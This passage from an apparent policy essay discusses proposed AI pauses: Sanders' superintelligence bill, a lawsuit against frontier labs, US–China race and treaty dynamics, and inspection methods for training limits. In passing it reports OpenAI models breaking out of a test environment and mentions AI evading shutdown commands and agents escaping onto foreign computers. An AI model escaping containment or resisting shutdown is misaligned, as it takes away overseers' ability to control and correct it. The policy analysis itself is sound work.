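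The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. The objection is plausible, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, and a prosecutor could argue that an agent able to do that could also evade a shutdown command. Supporters might welcome this, since they want a pause anyway, but then the bill would ban much more than its title suggests.

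Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would attract. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) is a priority for the next Congress.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The lawsuit does not need new legislation because it relies on California's existing laws against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity.

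California courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of it. They would also have to persuade a judge to halt an entire industry under a law written mainly for ordinary commercial misconduct. A complete victory is therefore unlikely. If they did win, the order would bind the leading American companies at once and cause a much longer delay than a pause by one company.

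### A small developer abroad

Suppose a ten-person company in a country with no AI law downloads a Chinese open-weight model. It rents 512 chips for twelve days, trains the model as an agent and publishes the new weights. The measures above would affect it very differently:

| Measure | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | probably none, unless it becomes a provider because the original model's computation is unknown |
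| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | none, because it uses too little computation and earns too little |
| Chinese registration rules | could keep it from offering a service to the Chinese public |
| Chinese export controls, if adopted | could deny it the next Chinese base model, but not the one it has |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if passed | could keep a banned system out of the American market, but could hardly stop training abroad |
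| The November lawsuit, if successful | no direct effect, though it would have fewer new American models to learn from |

Even if the company became a provider under EU law, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a business with no assets in Europe. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but the Act exempts those that release open models without systemic risk. The Commission could still tell European businesses not to use the model.

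Governments have more influence over the companies such a developer depends on. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American policy institute, argues in *You Can't Export Control the Future* that policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, identity systems and other points where AI connects to the outside world. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent hundreds of chips, and to cut off any whose agents attack other systems. It could also order a website such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model, which would make the model harder to find, though existing copies would remain.

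Governments can regulate the use of large models more easily than small ones. At one byte per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which requires nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3 would need 18 of these chips even at half a byte per parameter. Few people own that much hardware, and most would have to rent it from a company that a government can regulate. Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model takes up only 9 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a home graphics card.

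Cloud companies would also struggle to recognise dangerous training. A run like R1's looks much like any other job, so they would have to inspect what the customer was training, which honest customers would resist. They could more easily notice misuse afterwards, when an agent running on their chips starts to attack other computers. If the agent runs on someone's own machine, the police have only the ordinary laws against hacking and fraud, and they still have to find its owner.

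## Would a country that held back be overtaken, and could states agree?

A government that restrains its own laboratories has to consider what other countries will do. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for both remarks.

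Amodei spent the autumn calling for a slower pace, but on 6 December he too opposed a pause by the United States alone. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" and added, "but we should try". He thinks it more realistic that democracies will constrain China with security measures and export controls, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

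### How long a country could pause

Johnson's claim is much stronger for a long moratorium than for a short one. Suppose the best Chinese developers are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in May, or that they would need 13 months to catch up without American models to learn from. If they kept up their pace throughout, an American pause would leave them here:

| Length of the pause | Eight months behind at the start | Thirteen months behind at the start |
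|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months behind | 10 months behind |
| 12 months | 4 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 24 months | 16 months ahead | 11 months ahead |

The figures for a Chinese lead are probably too high, because Chinese developers would have to make their own discoveries once they passed where the Americans had stopped. In January, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed American chip controls. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) also reports that one analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips.

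Amodei thinks a global pause could give researchers a year or two to work on safety. If the United States paused alone for that long, it would probably lose its lead. His company's six-week delay carries little risk of that.

It is less clear what a country would lose by falling a few months behind. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies change the balance of power, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that they do so slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Ding found similarly long timelines for more than ten general-purpose technologies. If AI follows this pattern, a rival gains little military advantage from having slightly better models for half a year.

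Ding concedes that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. In that case a lead of a few months might grow quickly, and losing it could be disastrous. But a country racing through such a period would also have less time to make sure it could control its systems.

### How China reads calls to slow down

Chinese officials treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

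The critics' main evidence is in the essay itself. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants both to secure China's cooperation on pacing and to deny it chips, computing power and models. Others suspected a financial motive. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion from its first sale of shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had raised the same suspicion in June, when Anthropic suggested a pause days after reportedly filing for the sale.

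Some of the criticism went too far. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down", but OpenAI had paused some of its training a month earlier. Anthropic's delay, announced in November, is further evidence against his claim. Commercial motives don't show that the danger is imaginary.

China could reasonably fear that a "speed limit" shared by both countries, as Amodei proposes, would freeze the American lead. Open-weight models trailed the leaders by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or seven months of progress. If a rule halved the pace of progress for everyone, the followers would stay 8 points behind for as long as it lasted, and that gap would equal almost 14 months of progress at the slower pace. China has good reason to prefer a fixed ceiling, which would let it catch up and then hold both countries at the same level.

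### Chinese voices for limits

On 2 December, at a conference on AI governance in Hong Kong, senior Chinese researchers again rejected the American calls. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report of the discussion. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him opposing restrictions that hinder development "because of one concern or another".

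But Gao would allow restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei worries about much the same systems, so the two men disagree mainly about whether to slow work on other systems. Gao's rule would be hard to apply in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

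Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

China's premier, Li Qiang, has also warned that the world risks "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulate too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. Some of the country's best-known AI experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes as pivotal to how China governs advanced AI.

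Sceptics suspect that Chinese warnings about AI are meant to trick foreigners into slowing down. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* replies that the warnings have mainly shaped opinion inside China, where the scientists who issue them are among the most prominent voices on the subject. That would be surprising if the warnings were meant to deceive Americans.

Companies seem less concerned. After the World AI Conference in July, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and seldom as their own research priority. A Chinese laboratory is therefore unlikely to stop voluntarily, but it might if Beijing ordered it to.

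### The September summit

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Ten days earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, said any agreement was "a long way" off because the two governments had not even settled which models to test or how to test them (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*).

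China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord for American companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

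In early December it was unclear whether the channel was working. According to Kanchwala, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have followed up on it at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

A hotline could be a useful first step, even though it doesn't restrict training, because officials have to agree on what they will report. Gong suggested they start by aligning their definitions of an AI accident. An agent that escapes into another country's computers would be an obvious case to include, since both governments would want to know that it was not a deliberate attack.

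### What a treaty would have to limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. They would also register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and let inspectors monitor it.

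The draft treaty's limits are far stricter than any law in force. DeepSeek would have broken both with R1, because its base model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the reinforcement learning another 1.6 × 10²³. The second limit is the same for every model, so it also closes a gap in the EU's rules, which let an outsider add more training to a large base model than to a small one.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would gradually let developers achieve more within a fixed limit on computation. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve as much in 4.2 years as one of 10²⁶ does today. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured, 1.9-fold a year, it would take about seven years. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would eventually restrict ordinary university projects. Scher and colleagues would instead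 prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would presumably cover work on training across many small sites, such as DiLoCo.

A research ban is the part of an agreement most open to abuse and evasion. Chips take up space and use electricity, but a few people can work out an algorithm on paper and test it on a small computer. The ban would also stop some research that has peaceful uses. But researchers need large experiments to find out whether an idea works at scale, and inspectors could detect those, so the ban could slow progress considerably even if many people broke it in private.

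### How an inspector could recognise training

If the race is an assurance game, a country will stop only if it is confident that the other has stopped. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder, partly because a model spends much of its time generating text both in reinforcement learning and when serving customers. In Xiaomi's run, writing and grading attempts accounted for 57% of the computation.

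Training differs from ordinary use mainly in that it repeatedly changes the model's weights. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps in 198 hours, or about one every 69 seconds. After each step, the chips that generate the answers need the new weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the 512 answers in a step average 10,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, they take up about 20 megabytes, so a full copy of the weights is more than 30,000 times larger. Even if the same chips generate the answers and train the model, they have to exchange large amounts of data to synchronize each update.

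An inspection could use this difference in several steps:

1. Inspectors match the chips on the site against sales records, and the operator declares which model each group of chips will run.
2. The operator hands over a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if any weight changes but does not reveal the weights.
3. Devices on the network cables record the traffic into and out of each group of chips.
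4. Inspectors later pick random parts of the record and run the same inputs through the declared model, on a computer that both countries trust.
5. If the outputs match, the chips were running that model. If the weights were changing, the outputs would gradually drift away from the declared model's.
6. Inspectors check any unexplained bursts of traffic, which could be new weights on their way to other chips.

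The match would never be perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on separate devices that tap network cables or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88). But a secret data centre would escape all three technical layers at once, and the remaining three would expose it 66% of the time.

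An operator could also make its training look more like ordinary use. It could train only a small set of added parameters, perhaps a thousandth of the total, and send less than a gigabyte per update. Or it could generate the attempts openly, as if for customers, and move the successful ones to a hidden site that did only the updates, so that it had to hide less than half the computation. Inspectors could check whether the customers exist, but repeated attempts at one task wouldn't prove training, because ordinary users also retry.

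Verification creates its own risk because the trusted computer would hold both countries' most valuable models. The equipment would have to report whether a test had passed without revealing weights or customers' data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools have not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent. They also want safeguards against governments using the system to concentrate power. Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military data centre, so an agreement would have to exclude the chips there or use equipment that both armed forces trust.

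### How small a run inspectors would have to find

Baker and colleagues consider rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. DeepSeek used 512 chips to train R1, and Together AI used only 64 to train DeepSWE-Preview.

In a declared data centre, inspectors could find even fairly small runs by random checks. If a forbidden run takes up a share f of the chips' time and inspectors check n random chip-hours, the chance of finding it is

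P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A site with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. R1's reinforcement learning would take up 0.2% of that, so inspectors would need about 1,470 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. The table compares three runs, and includes the time each would take on 16 chips, which the draft treaty would not require anyone to register:

| Reinforcement learning the size of | Compared with the 10²³ limit | Checks needed in the large data centre | Time on 16 chips |
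|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview's | one-tenth of it | 23,400 | 24 days |
| R1's | 1.6 times | 1,470 | just over a year |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro's | 14 times | 165 | over nine years |

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise forbidden work when they check it. If they recognised it only one time in ten, they would need roughly ten times as many checks, or about 14,700 for R1. Re-running that many chip-hours would still be very little work compared with 72 million.

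Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Sixteen chips could produce a modest agent like DeepSWE-Preview in under a month. No realistic inspection system would detect that run, though the treaty would allow it. Sixteen chips could not in practice repeat R1's training, even over a year, because their combined memory holds little more than the model itself and training needs several times as much.

The size of the training runs that inspectors must be able to detect therefore depends on the agreement's goal. To delay agents more capable than today's best, inspectors mainly need to find runs at least as large as Xiaomi's, which need hundreds or thousands of chips to finish within months. To stop anyone from training a useful agent, they would have to find runs as small as DeepSWE's all over the world, which is hopeless.

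Even the first aim gets harder with time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using models falls 13-fold a year. If the computation needed to train a given agent fell as quickly, a run that matched Xiaomi's would fall below the 10²³ limit after about a year. Training computation may fall more slowly, but a treaty that limited only computation would still need regular revision.

### An agreement among a few states

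A treaty would not need every country at the start. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. If both countries joined, along with Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, the four would control most existing clusters and the supply of advanced chips. They could offer chips to countries that accepted inspections and refuse them to others.

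This would be enough to stop most frontier training for some years, but not to enforce MIRI's limits everywhere. A country outside the agreement could exceed 10²⁴ operations in 90 days with about 325 chips. It could also start from existing open-weight models, and more may follow, since Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at the World AI Conference (DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*). An agreement to limit training would therefore have to limit future releases too, or a country outside it could get most of the benefit of a new base model without training one.

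MIRI's draft deals with holdouts more forcefully, letting members act against a state that was building superintelligence, if necessary by sabotaging or destroying its hardware. The threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war. Members would also need very reliable intelligence, because a large data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or serving one.

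Another serious objection is that a member could run a hidden project, and the first country to cheat might gain a decisive lead. With 32,500 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 90 days, and developers usually need many experiments first. If inspectors checked every month, the other side would probably have some warning before the run ended and could resume its own training. To do that, the honest country would have to keep its chips and staff ready, which would also make it easier for that country to cheat.

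Others object that the politics make all this irrelevant. Scher and colleagues write that there is not yet the political will for such an agreement, and Trump's remarks in October support that view. But governments could begin with something narrower. Amodei's minimum is a promise by both countries not to use AI to develop biological weapons. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that the two sides might discuss how to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI in attacks on banks or critical infrastructure, since neither government wants such attacks.

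A broader agreement would probably have to include chips. Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that export controls and American blacklists were now their main grievance, and several people argued that limits on computing power can undermine safety. The United States could relax some controls in exchange for inspections, and sell only chips with built-in verification features. China would gain something by joining, and inspectors would know where more of its chips were. If the agreement collapsed, however, China would keep the chips and be better able to race. An American government would therefore want to deliver them in small batches as inspections succeeded, but China would want the first batch before it let the inspectors in.
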